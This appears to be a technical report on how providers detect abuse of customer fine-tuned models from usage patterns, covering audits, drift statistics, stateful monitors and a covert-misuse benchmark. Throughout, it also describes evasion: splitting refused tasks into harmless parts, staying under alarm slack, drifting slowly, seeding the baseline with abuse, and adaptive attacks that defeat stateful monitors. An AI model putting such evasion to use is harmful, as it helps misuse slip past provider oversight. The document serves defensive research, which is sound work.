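# Detecting abuse of customer fine-tuned AI models from usage patterns

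## What a fine-tuned model is and what its provider can see

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, so that the model does one job better or writes in a particular style. Several companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains a version of its model on them, and the customer then sends requests to that version over the internet. Typical uses are routine, such as sorting support tickets or writing product descriptions. But a customer may also want such a model for fraud or propaganda, and can often make each answer look harmless on its own. Detecting abuse from usage patterns means looking across all the requests at what people ask of the model, how much, when, and from which linked accounts, and at how these change over time.

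The company that hosts the model is the *provider*. The account holder who has it fine-tuned is the *customer*, and the people who use the customer's product are *end users*. The model before the customer's training is the *base model*. The model after that training, which the provider serves only to that customer, is a *fine-tuned model* or *custom model*. There is little published evidence on the abuse of custom models. Most of the relevant knowledge comes from ordinary AI accounts or from people outside AI who detect payment fraud and fake accounts, so applying it to custom models takes some care.

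### From upload to use

OpenAI's public documentation describes the steps for fine-tuning a model. The customer first writes a training file of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer then uploads the file and starts a training job by specifying the file, a base model and a training method. The job takes minutes or hours. When it finishes, OpenAI issues a private identifier that begins with "ft:" and contains the base model's name. The customer uses this identifier in place of an ordinary model's name in each request to the fine-tuned model. OpenAI bills those requests to the customer's account.

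One customer can own several related fine-tuned models. OpenAI keeps up to three checkpoints from each job, which are usable snapshots of the model from different points in its training, and a customer can also fine-tune a fine-tuned model again. Counting requests separately for each model therefore splits one customer's activity across several counts.

The provider handles two sorts of information. *Content* is the text itself, meaning the training examples, prompts and answers. *Metadata* is facts about the text and the account behind it, such as the time, the volume, the network address, the payment details and the API key (a password-like code that a program sends with each request). OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists what a job's record contains, *Usage* lists the counts the company keeps of requests, and *Audit logs* covers actions on the account. ConductAtlas, a website that archives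 companies' terms, quotes the clause of OpenAI's privacy policy on sign-up details and a second clause, captured in March 2026, on network addresses and the time of each request.

| Step | Content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | None | Name, contact details, payment card, transaction history |
| Uploading a training file | Every example prompt and its desired answer | File name, size, time of upload |
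| Running the training job | Test examples, if the customer supplies any | Owning organisation, base model, start and finish times, amount of text processed, any name the customer chose for the model |
| Using the model | Prompts and answers | Number of requests, text in and out, cost, key, project, account member, model, time, network address |
| Managing the account | None | Email address, network address and key behind each logged action, such as the creation of a new key |

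The counts in OpenAI's *Usage* are broken down by minute, hour or day, which is fine enough to distinguish office-hours use from a script that runs all night. OpenAI shows customers these counts, so it holds at least this much data. Network addresses are less helpful where a customer's own server forwards what end users type, because each request then carries the server's address.

Metadata show the scale and timing of use and which accounts have a common owner, and they stay readable when the text is not. But only the content shows what somebody asked for, so metadata alone can easily mislead. For example, OpenAI describes how Indeed, a job site, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations. The custom model needed prompts 80% shorter, costs fell, and Indeed went from under one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. On a chart of volume, this legitimate growth could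 look like a hijacked account.

The provider's access to content also depends on its contract with the customer. OpenAI's customer agreement, not its *Europe privacy policy*, governs content that the company processes for business customers through its API, the interface that programs use to send requests. Some providers offer *zero data retention*, a contract term under which they do not store prompts and answers after processing them.

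### Why one answer at a time is not enough

A provider can test a finished model before deployment, that is, before the customer can use it. It can also run a *single-request check*, which applies a filter or classifier to one prompt and answer without considering any others. In *usage-pattern monitoring*, the provider looks for abuse across many requests, including their number, timing, topics and source. A *stateful monitor* is software for this that stores information about earlier requests and uses it to evaluate new ones.

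In practice these overlap. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a classifier that rates the risk of each request to GPT-5, which is a single-request check. OpenAI also counts the results, which is a rudimentary form of usage-pattern monitoring. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, it gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. However, GPT-5 is an ordinary model, and OpenAI documents its safeguards for custom models separately.

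Checking a single request works only if the harm is present in that one exchange, and often it isn't. Many tasks are dual-use. An email asking a client to confirm their bank details may be routine office work or part of a fraud, and the wording can be identical in both cases. Sometimes the harm comes from scale, as when someone generates five thousand enthusiastic restaurant reviews from invented diners to mislead customers. A more accurate filter would not help there, because each review is harmless on its own.

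A user can also split a task that the provider forbids into parts, each an ordinary question in its field, and assemble the answers elsewhere. The parts may arrive days apart or through different accounts. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty because the customer influences how the model writes. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, showed that defences which look for individual harmful training examples or requests are fundamentally limited against deliberate misuse of fine-tuning.

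Single-request checks are still worth having because they work from the first request, before any pattern exists, and they stop people who make no effort to hide.

### Checks before deployment

If the answers are hard to judge one by one, the provider can instead judge the model before anyone uses it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses every finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many of the model's answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed.

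A fixed set of questions will miss a model that behaves badly only in circumstances its owner knows about. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more flexible method on models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read the training file, question the base and fine-tuned models side by side, and run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers prepared eight models with attacks from the published literature and five benign ones, then audited each 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in all.

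With every tool available, the auditor detected 56.2% of the abusive cases at a false positive rate of 1%. A false positive is an honest customer or model that the check flags as abusive. The training file was the most useful resource. An auditor that could only read the training data caught 23.1% of the abusive cases at the same false positive rate, while one that could only question the two models caught 1.4%. Combining several audits also helped. A senior auditor that reviewed ten separate audits, with access to the data and both models, detected 49.4% with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

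The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because, for any one set of tools, it amounts to one false alarm in a hundred audits of just five honest models. When the researchers set the threshold so high that no honest model failed, the auditor with the full set of tools caught only 6.2%. Some of the false alarms also had some basis. For instance, an honest model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its replies were not very useful.

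Eight of the thirteen models in the experiment were abusive. Among real customers, the *base rate* (the share of all accounts or models that are abusive) is presumably far lower, which would also make the *precision* of any check (the share of flagged cases that are abusive) far lower.

Egler and colleagues set out to stop abusive models before deployment and left monitoring during use to future work. Their result is a good reason to do that work. At the 1% setting, more than four in ten audits of abusive models raised no flag, and a provider relying on the audit alone would have deployed those models.

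### What sets a custom model apart

The training file for a custom model indicates what the customer plans to use the model for. This gives the provider something to compare later requests against, which it lacks for an ordinary AI account, whose owner may reasonably ask about tax law and then about sonnets. OpenAI advises customers to fill the file with the prompts and answers they expect in their application, as realistic as possible. If an honest customer follows that advice, later requests should resemble the file.

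The provider can then use the file and the first weeks of traffic as a *baseline*, a record of normal use to compare with new traffic. It looks for *drift*, a change over time in the mix of requests, which can be measured with several statistical methods. If a model that a customer trained on insurance claims begins to receive requests for love letters in four languages, the change is worth reviewing even if each request is harmless.

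How useful this is depends on the customer. Ten training examples reveal very little about the intended use. Someone who plans abuse can upload a misleading or vague file, and a model tuned only for a friendly tone has no narrow use to depart from. Honest businesses also add products and enter new markets, so drift is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove abuse by itself.

A custom model has one owner, who is responsible for it, and perhaps thousands of end users with whom the provider has no direct contact. To tell these users apart, OpenAI offers safety identifiers, scrambled codes that the customer attaches to requests to identify each end user without revealing a name. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one person and block only that person. But OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers without requiring them, and a customer has to supply them separately for each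 OpenAI interface. If a customer leaves them out, the requests from all its end users appear together under one account.

The same suspicious traffic can come from different people. The owner may have built the model for harm, an end user may be abusing a legitimate product, or someone may have stolen the customer's key. A sudden switch to an unfamiliar network address would suggest theft, while a few bad requests among many ordinary ones would suggest an end user. If nearly everything the model does lies outside its declared purpose, suspicion falls on the owner. A provider that cannot tell these cases apart risks shutting down an honest business because of one of its users.

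### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start jobs, though existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. After that date OpenAI will have no new training files to inspect or newly finished models to test, so monitoring models during use will be its main remaining check.

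It will not have that role at OpenAI for long. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, under a notice dated 22 April 2026. On 14 October, the company announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, will shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model just before the January training deadline can use it for about a week. OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so a few custom models may stay available longer.

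Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Foundry, is moving more slowly. Customers who had started fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini there by 31 March 2026 could continue until at least the end of September, and Microsoft plans to keep the resulting models in service until 31 March 2027. It reports that hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through fine-tuned versions of the two models. That averages billions of tokens per customer, far more than human reviewers could read, so any monitoring at this scale has to be largely automatic.

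Other companies still take new fine-tuning work, much of it on open-weight models, whose *weights* (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab marked its fine-tuning service's first anniversary in October with *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers to turn open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own". The cloud company Crusoe opened a similar service in July. It returns the finished weights to the customer, who can run them on Crusoe's machines or download them and run them anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026).

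Once a customer downloads a fine-tuned model, the provider can no longer monitor its usage patterns. The provider still has the account details and whatever it kept from the training job, but it receives no further prompts, counts or network addresses. It can then restrict use only by contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the company's weights or a modified version of them, forbids a long list of uses from fraud to weapons, and makes customers responsible for their own users. To enforce the policy against a model on somebody else's computer, the company would have to learn of the abuse from an outside source.

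Many customers will stay on the provider's machines anyway, because running a model themselves is a chore, and everything in the table above still applies to them. Customers who expect the provider to monitor them have the strongest reason to download the weights.

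## Statistical theory: signals in the traffic of one custom model

To use a baseline, a provider has to measure how far new traffic has moved from it and decide how much movement is too much. Banks, factories and network operators have faced the same problem for decades, and many of their methods apply here. Both abuse and ordinary business can affect any of the four signals in a single custom model's traffic: the mix of topics, the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on a few tasks or templates, and sudden shifts.

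Providers have confirmed little about which methods they use. Amazon confirms in *Resource Hijacking*, an AWS security page about its model-hosting service Bedrock, that its threat detection product GuardDuty detects abuse of language models from anomalous behaviour, but it does not name the statistics involved. GuardDuty protects customers from intruders, so it is not evidence that Amazon looks for customers who misuse their own models. OpenAI has confirmed a simpler method for GPT-5, the count of high-risk requests described above. Providers may apply the formulas below to custom models, but this is an inference from general statistical practice.

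### The mix of topics

The data here are the prompts, which the provider can sort into categories. It then compares each category's share of recent requests with its share in the baseline. Banks do the same when they check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people whose records went into a credit-scoring model. Their usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI):

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

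Here ln is the natural logarithm. A category whose share has stayed the same adds nothing. One that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a customer-support model handles three tasks, and their shares change as follows:

| Task | Old share | New share | Added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking orders | 70% | 30% | 0.34 |
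| Handling returns | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Drafting messages | 10% | 50% | 0.64 |

The total is about 0.98. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports a rule of thumb from credit scoring that a score below 0.1 means no substantial change and a score of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. By that rule, this model's use has changed a great deal. The owner may have started writing scam messages with it, but the index would be exactly the same if the owner's company had instead added a button that drafts replies for its staff.

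The alarm level is only a convention. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets it at 0.2. Du Pisanie and colleagues also point out that a fixed level doesn't account for the number of requests or categories. With few requests, chance alone pushes the score up. For unchanged traffic, the average score is roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of new requests. A model with legitimate, unchanged traffic, 11 topics and only 40 requests a week would therefore average about 0.25, which is above the 0.2 alarm level.

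With large samples, ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem and flag differences too small to matter. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, the share of men among 100,000 bank clients moves from 50% to 50.5%. The probability of a change at least that large arising by chance is 0.15%, so a standard test counts it as significant, though few lenders would care. The PSI, which measures the size of the change, is only 0.0001. For a busy model, measuring the size of a change is therefore more useful than testing whether there has been any change.

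The index is undefined when a category is missing from the baseline, because the formula divides by zero. This is a problem because new topics are among the changes a provider would most like to notice. A common fix is to assign the missing category a tiny baseline share, but the result depends on the share chosen. If a new topic takes 5% of requests, the index is about 0.19 with an assigned share of 0.1% and about 0.31 with 0.01%. It seems better to report new topics separately.

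### Comparing meanings instead of categories

Fixed categories also miss changes within a category. If the support model already drafts many messages, a switch from delivery notices to scam messages may not change any category's share of traffic.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Where is my parcel?" and "My order hasn't arrived" would have similar embeddings although they share hardly any words. The provider can compare the embeddings of baseline requests with those of new traffic using a *two-sample test*, a procedure for deciding whether two samples could have come from the same source. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting such changes in deliberately altered datasets. Two-sample tests worked best when a previously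 trained classifier first reduced the data to a simpler form.

One widely used test is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out in full. Its squared value is:

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the new requests − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

A function called a kernel computes each similarity, typically giving 1 for identical points and nearly 0 for distant ones. If the new requests resemble the baseline as much as they resemble one another, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. If similarity averages 0.8 within each group but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Gretton and colleagues proved that, with a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But a high value shows only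 that the distributions differ, and abuse may not be the reason.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested MMD as a way to detect model extraction in simulated traffic to ordinary hosted models. In model extraction, someone sends a model thousands of harmless-looking questions to train a copy on the answers. The researchers embedded the questions and compared windows of 1,500 with a pool of honest ones. They set the alarm level at the 95th percentile of the scores from comparing honest batches with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

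Across 14 pairings of attack and honest questions, the test flagged 0.3% of honest windows and every window that consisted entirely of attack questions. It flagged 93.7% of windows with 10% attack questions and 59.0% of those with 5%. In a separate check on five of the pairings, with 5% attack questions, shrinking the window from 1,500 questions to 100 reduced detection from 74.4% to 1.2%.

Attackers could also hide to some extent. In one setting, Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose questions that looked more like honest traffic. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the stolen copy also fell, from 76% to 67%. It is unclear whether a fraudster would face a similar tradeoff, since a scam message may work better if it resembles ordinary business correspondence.

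I expect the false positive rate to be higher than 0.3% in practice, because real users' behavior changes over time. In the test, the honest windows came from the same datasets as the honest baseline, so the two differed only by random sampling.

### How much honest traffic drifts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared prompts across times and places in a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's ordinary models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average and prompts from different places 0.05, although all were in English. Later prompts tended to be longer and more structured. These users could chat about anything, so traffic to a narrow custom model should drift less. Still, a customer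 who opens an office in another country could easily set off a topic alarm.

Drift also affects the choice of baseline. The training file is available before the first request arrives, but its proportions may be wrong. A customer might train on equal numbers of examples for each task so the model learns the rare ones. If the support model's training file were split into equal thirds, its normal 70/20/10 traffic would have a PSI of 0.62 on the first day. Early traffic gives more accurate proportions, but the provider has to wait for it, and it may already include abuse. A reasonable compromise is to use the training file to judge which topics belong and early traffic to judge how common each should be.

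### Volume and timing

To monitor volume, the provider needs only counts of requests per hour or day. Abuse might appear as a steady increase while someone produces fake reviews, or as a script running all night on a model that normally serves an office. The obvious check is a fixed limit, such as 2,000 requests a day for a model that usually receives 1,000. This catches a large burst but misses a rise that stays below the limit, however long it lasts.

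The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, catches moderate rises by adding them up. It dates from a 1954 paper on industrial inspection by the statistician E. S. Page. Each day the provider calculates:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's requests − normal requests − slack)

The slack allows for ordinary variation, and the zero stops quiet days from making the total negative, which would delay the detection of later abuse. For example, a model might have a normal level of 1,000 requests a day, a slack of 100 and an alarm that triggers when the total exceeds 1,000. If traffic rises to 1,300 a day, each day adds 200 to the total. The total reaches 1,000 on day five and 1,200 on day six, which triggers the alarm, whereas traffic at that level would never trigger the fixed limit of 2,000.

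*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, recommends setting the slack at half the rise you want to detect quickly. It also compares how long the two methods take, on average, to raise an alarm. In the table below, the fixed limit is three standard deviations (a measure of ordinary variation) from normal, and CUSUM uses a slack of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of five.

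| Rise, in standard deviations | Days to alarm, fixed limit | Days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small rises and slightly slower for very large ones, so engineers often run both.

These figures assume that each day's count is independent of the last, which isn't true of AI traffic. The best evidence is from *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), which studied 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on one hosting platform. Of these models, 5,252 were private deployments by individual users, including fine-tuned models, though the study does not report most results for them separately. Most models received their requests in bursts. For many of these, busy periods tended to follow busy periods and quiet ones to follow quiet ones. Traffic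 also varied with the hour and the day of the week. *ServeGen* (2025), another study of production traffic, found that the rate and burstiness of requests shift over time.

A weekly rhythm alone can nearly trigger the alarm. Suppose an honest office sends 1,300 requests each weekday and 250 each weekend day, an average of 1,000 a day. Its CUSUM total climbs by 200 each weekday, reaches 1,000 on Friday and falls back to zero by Sunday. One extra weekday request would trigger the alarm. The provider can avoid this by comparing each day with the same day in earlier weeks, which requires several weeks of history.

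Growth is harder to allow for. Indeed's jump in traffic after fine-tuning would have set off any of these alarms. But a customer who knew the settings could add 99 requests a day, which is within the slack, and make about 36,000 extra requests a year without raising the total.

### Concentration on a few tasks or templates

Some abuse consists of one task repeated many times. To look for it, the provider can use the same category counts but ask how evenly the requests are spread. The usual measure is *entropy*:

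entropy = − sum over all categories of share × log₂(share)

A model with eight equally common tasks has an entropy of 3 bits. If one task grows to 93% of traffic and the other seven shrink to 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.56 bits. Network security staff have long used such drops as a warning. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites earlier findings that attacks that flood a computer with traffic sharply reduce the entropy of its destination ports (the numbered channels that receive the traffic), while normal traffic maintains it.

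Entropy can supplement a topic measure but is a poor substitute for one, because it does not show which task has grown. If the support model's shares went from 70/20/10 to 10/20/70, its entropy would stay at 1.16 bits, although the PSI would be about 2.3. In the earlier example, where the shares moved to 30/20/50, entropy rises to 1.49 bits because the work is more evenly spread.

Counting near-duplicates works at a finer level. The provider treats two prompts as near-duplicates if their embeddings are very close or if they share most of their wording, then calculates:

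near-duplicate share = requests with at least one near-duplicate / all requests

Five thousand requests for restaurant reviews that differ only in the name of the restaurant would score close to 100%, but so would the traffic of a legitimate model that writes product descriptions from a catalogue. Customers often fine-tune a model because they have one repetitive job for it, so concentration is much weaker evidence of abuse on a custom model than on a general chat account. Even among ordinary chat users, Seegmiller and Preum saw signs in a small sample that the heaviest users send templated prompts, probably because they have built the model into their work.

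*Repeated refusals* are a stronger sign of abuse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for near-duplicates of prompts that the model has already refused. Someone who rewords a refused request twenty times is probably trying to get around the refusal. Software that automatically resends failed requests can also cause repeated refusals, but it usually sends exact copies, which the provider can exclude from the count.

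### Sudden shifts

Knowing when a model's traffic changed can help explain why. If it changed suddenly at 3 a.m. one day, the provider can look for the event that caused it, whereas a gradual change over a year may just mean that the business grew.

Statisticians call the search for such moments *change-point detection*. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using it on deployed AI systems and lists adversarial use among the reasons why their traffic may change. The data are a series of scores, one for each interaction, which the provider combines into a running statistic:

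alarm time = the first moment at which the running statistic exceeds the alarm level

CUSUM is one such statistic. A more general form of it weighs each request by how much more likely it would be after a change than before:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(probability after the change / probability before))

Suppose that 1% of requests to an insurance model normally have nothing to do with insurance, and the provider wants to notice a rise to 20%. Each off-topic request then adds ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0, to the running score, and each ordinary one subtracts about 0.21. If the alarm goes off above 7, any three off-topic requests within a run of twelve will trigger it. But at 1,000 requests a day, normal traffic would also trigger it by chance every two or three weeks, so the provider might well choose a higher threshold and accept slower detection.

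An abrupt change in traffic might mean that the owner used the model legitimately for a month and then began abusing it. It might equally mean that the customer launched a product or moved traffic from another model. Nixon and colleagues found one heavily used model whose traffic grew sharply in the middle of a month as many users became active at the same time. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may have been responsible. Methods for linking accounts are discussed later.

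Stolen credentials are another cause, in which case the owner is a victim. AWS describes how an intruder who takes over an account can run models on Bedrock and sell access to others while the account holder pays. Some intruders also request a higher usage quota, and AWS logs the request. AWS's description covers hosted models in general, and a thief may have little use for a model that sorts insurance claims when the same account offers a general-purpose one, so it makes sense to check whether use of the account's other models changed at the same time. A quota request just before the shift strengthens the case for theft if it also comes from an unfamiliar network address.

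### Combining the signals

None of these signals is strong by itself, so a provider will probably want a single score for each model. To put the signals on one scale, it can convert each into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its usual value. Two z-scores then combine as follows:

combined score = (first z-score + second z-score) / √(2 × (1 + ρ))

The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two signals in normal traffic. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) covers this case and warns that ignoring the correlation often badly distorts the error rate.

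Suppose daily requests and daily cost have a correlation of 0.9, and both are two standard deviations above normal on the same day. A provider that treated them as independent would calculate a combined score of 2.83, which legitimate traffic exceeds about one day in 430. The correct score is 2.05, which legitimate traffic exceeds about one day in 50. The provider would get more than eight times as many false alarms as it planned for, because it counted nearly the same information twice.

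It is easy to collect correlated signals without noticing. *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2014), a review of methods outside AI, describes tests in which the entropy of network addresses and the entropy of port numbers were strongly correlated and detected much the same anomalies. Measures of how computers behaved, such as the number of others they contacted, were less correlated and often detected more anomalies. In a custom model's traffic, entropy and the share of near-duplicates are likely to be correlated too. The simplest precaution is to pick one measure for each kind of signal.

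If the provider doesn't know the correlations, it can use the Cauchy combination test. This starts from *p-values*, the probability in each case that honest traffic would produce a result at least as extreme. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021) gives the formula:

combined statistic = sum over all signals of weight × tan((0.5 − p) × π)

The weights add up to 1. *Cauchy combination test* (2018) showed that correlation has only a limited effect on the extreme values of this statistic, which are what trigger alarms. Two copies of the same signal, each with a p-value of 0.02, give a combined p-value of 0.02, so the copy adds nothing. One strong signal still counts. With equal weights, p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 combine to about 0.003. The disadvantage is that two weak, independent signals don't reinforce each other much either.

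Even a correctly combined score measures only how unusual the traffic is. A successful product launch may change the topics, raise the volume and fill the traffic with a new template, all overnight. An honest customer would then have a very high score, and because abusive customers are rare, many of the highest scores may belong to honest ones.

### New and quiet models

All of these calculations need a record of normal use, and a new model has none. This is the *cold start* problem. A model that gets 20 requests a day would take 75 days to fill one of the 1,500-request windows that Liu and colleagues used, and a scam could be over by then.

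Models with little traffic also tend to receive it irregularly. *FineServe* (2026), a study of ordinary model traffic, found that periods of low load consist mainly of sporadic, irregular requests. *Prism* (2025) examined four sets of production traffic and found that, in two of them, many models went idle for more than ten seconds over 40 times an hour. It also describes the request rate at any given time as highly unpredictable. An average from such a model's first few days is therefore a poor estimate of its normal traffic.

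The provider can take a baseline from the training file or from similar models, such as other customers' support assistants. It can also make the alarm more sensitive at the start. In quality control, engineers sometimes start CUSUM at half the alarm level instead of zero after they restart a machine. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 observations to 430. In the example above, starting at 500 would trigger the alarm on day three instead of day six. But this works only if the provider already has a good estimate of normal volume, which a new customer's own traffic can't yet supply.

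### Gradual change

A provider that updates its baseline every week will avoid many false alarms from honest growth, but it will miss anyone who changes their usage slowly enough. Suppose the support model's owner shifts one percentage point of traffic a week from tracking orders to drafting messages. The first shift has a PSI of about 0.001 against the previous week, far below any alarm level. After 40 weeks, the shares have gone from 70/20/10 to 30/20/50, and the PSI against the original baseline is 0.98.

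The provider can catch a slow change by keeping the original baseline as well as the updated one, though the original becomes less relevant as honest customers change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, consider fixed baselines useless for groups of AI agents, which naturally drift as they interact, and develop charts that adapt to the drift. For a custom model, I think it makes sense to keep both baselines and have a person review the account if the gap between them is large. A review every few months would be enough to catch a change this slow, but not to stop it early.

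### Abuse from the first day

If a customer misuses a model from its first request, the provider records the abuse as normal. Later abuse matches that record, so there is no shift to detect.

Liu and colleagues tested a milder version by mixing attack questions into the supposedly honest baseline. With 1% contamination, the test still flagged only 1.1% of honest windows, but its detection of windows with 5% attack questions fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with 5% attack questions, because the latter now looked like the baseline. With 10% contamination, it flagged 93.9% of honest windows and none of those with 10% attack questions.

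More traffic does not help here because it only makes the wrong baseline more precise. The provider needs a baseline from outside the model's own traffic: the training file, the customer's stated purpose for the model, or the traffic of similar models. All three comparisons will fail to flag a customer who trains a model on polite payment reminders, declares that purpose, and then sends thousands of reminders to people who owe nothing. To catch that customer, the provider would need evidence other than traffic, such as a complaint from a recipient.

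## Controlled experiments: monitors that remember earlier requests

The formulas above reduce a model's traffic to a few numbers. A stateful monitor can instead keep the requests themselves or a compact record of them. Researchers first tested such monitors on image classifiers and more recently on language models. All the tests described here used ordinary models, so the results apply to custom models only by analogy.

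### Early work on image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as a type of road sign. Juuti and colleagues designed *PRADA* (2018) to catch model extraction, in which someone copies a classifier by sending it pictures. PRADA measures the distance from each new picture to the closest earlier one from the same client that the classifier put in the same category. Honest clients' distances roughly follow a bell curve. Someone copying the classifier generates many pictures artificially, often at regular distances from one another, which produces spikes in the distribution. Once a client has sent about 100 pictures, PRADA tests how well the distances fit the curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

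On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two copying methods after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false positives. On a model that reads road signs, the setting with no false positives missed one of four copying methods. A more sensitive setting caught all four and set off alarms on only 0.1% of 50-query blocks of honest traffic, but that figure leaves out a group of honest clients who sent successive photos of the same sign, as a car would while approaching it. Those clients caused many false alarms, and honest traffic to a custom model with one repetitive job could easily do the same.

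*D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA is insensitive to newer copying methods that use natural pictures. Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA to language-model requests. Their version flagged 7.3% of honest windows and 77.8% of windows made up entirely of attack questions, while their MMD test flagged 0.3% and 100%.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a monitor to detect a different kind of probing, the search for *adversarial examples*. These are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Finding one by trial and error usually takes thousands of nearly identical queries. The monitor stores a compact encoding of each picture an account sends and compares every new picture with its 50 nearest neighbours in that store. It flags the account if their average distance from the new picture is too small.

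Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections first. If the provider closed the account at each detection, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. This rate applies to each picture, so an honest customer sending 1,000 a day would trigger about one false alarm a day.

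*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attackers who adapted to this monitor and three similar ones could defeat all four. Several attempted repairs made little difference. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a stricter design. The same adaptive attack defeats it only by adding so much noise that the altered picture no longer serves its purpose. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rates of a broad class of these monitors and showed how detection trades off against false positives.

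These monitors look for the unnatural series of queries that the attack requires. Fraud and propaganda don't require one, so a monitor for language models also has to consider the content of the requests.

### The covert-misuse benchmark

The main experiment of this kind is in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. The attacker has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model with no safeguards. The benchmark measures how much the strong model helps the attacker (*uplift*) and how easily a provider could notice (*detectability*).

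uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help − share the weak model completes alone

This works only with tasks that the weak model can't do and the strong model refuses. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. They kept the questions that Claude refused to answer, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several more permissive strong models answered the same way. About 1% of the candidates met all three criteria, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. The researchers also produced 15 on cybersecurity.

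GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused most of them. When the attacker split the questions into parts, the score rose to 50.6%. Some of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses, so the formula subtracts the weak model's score.

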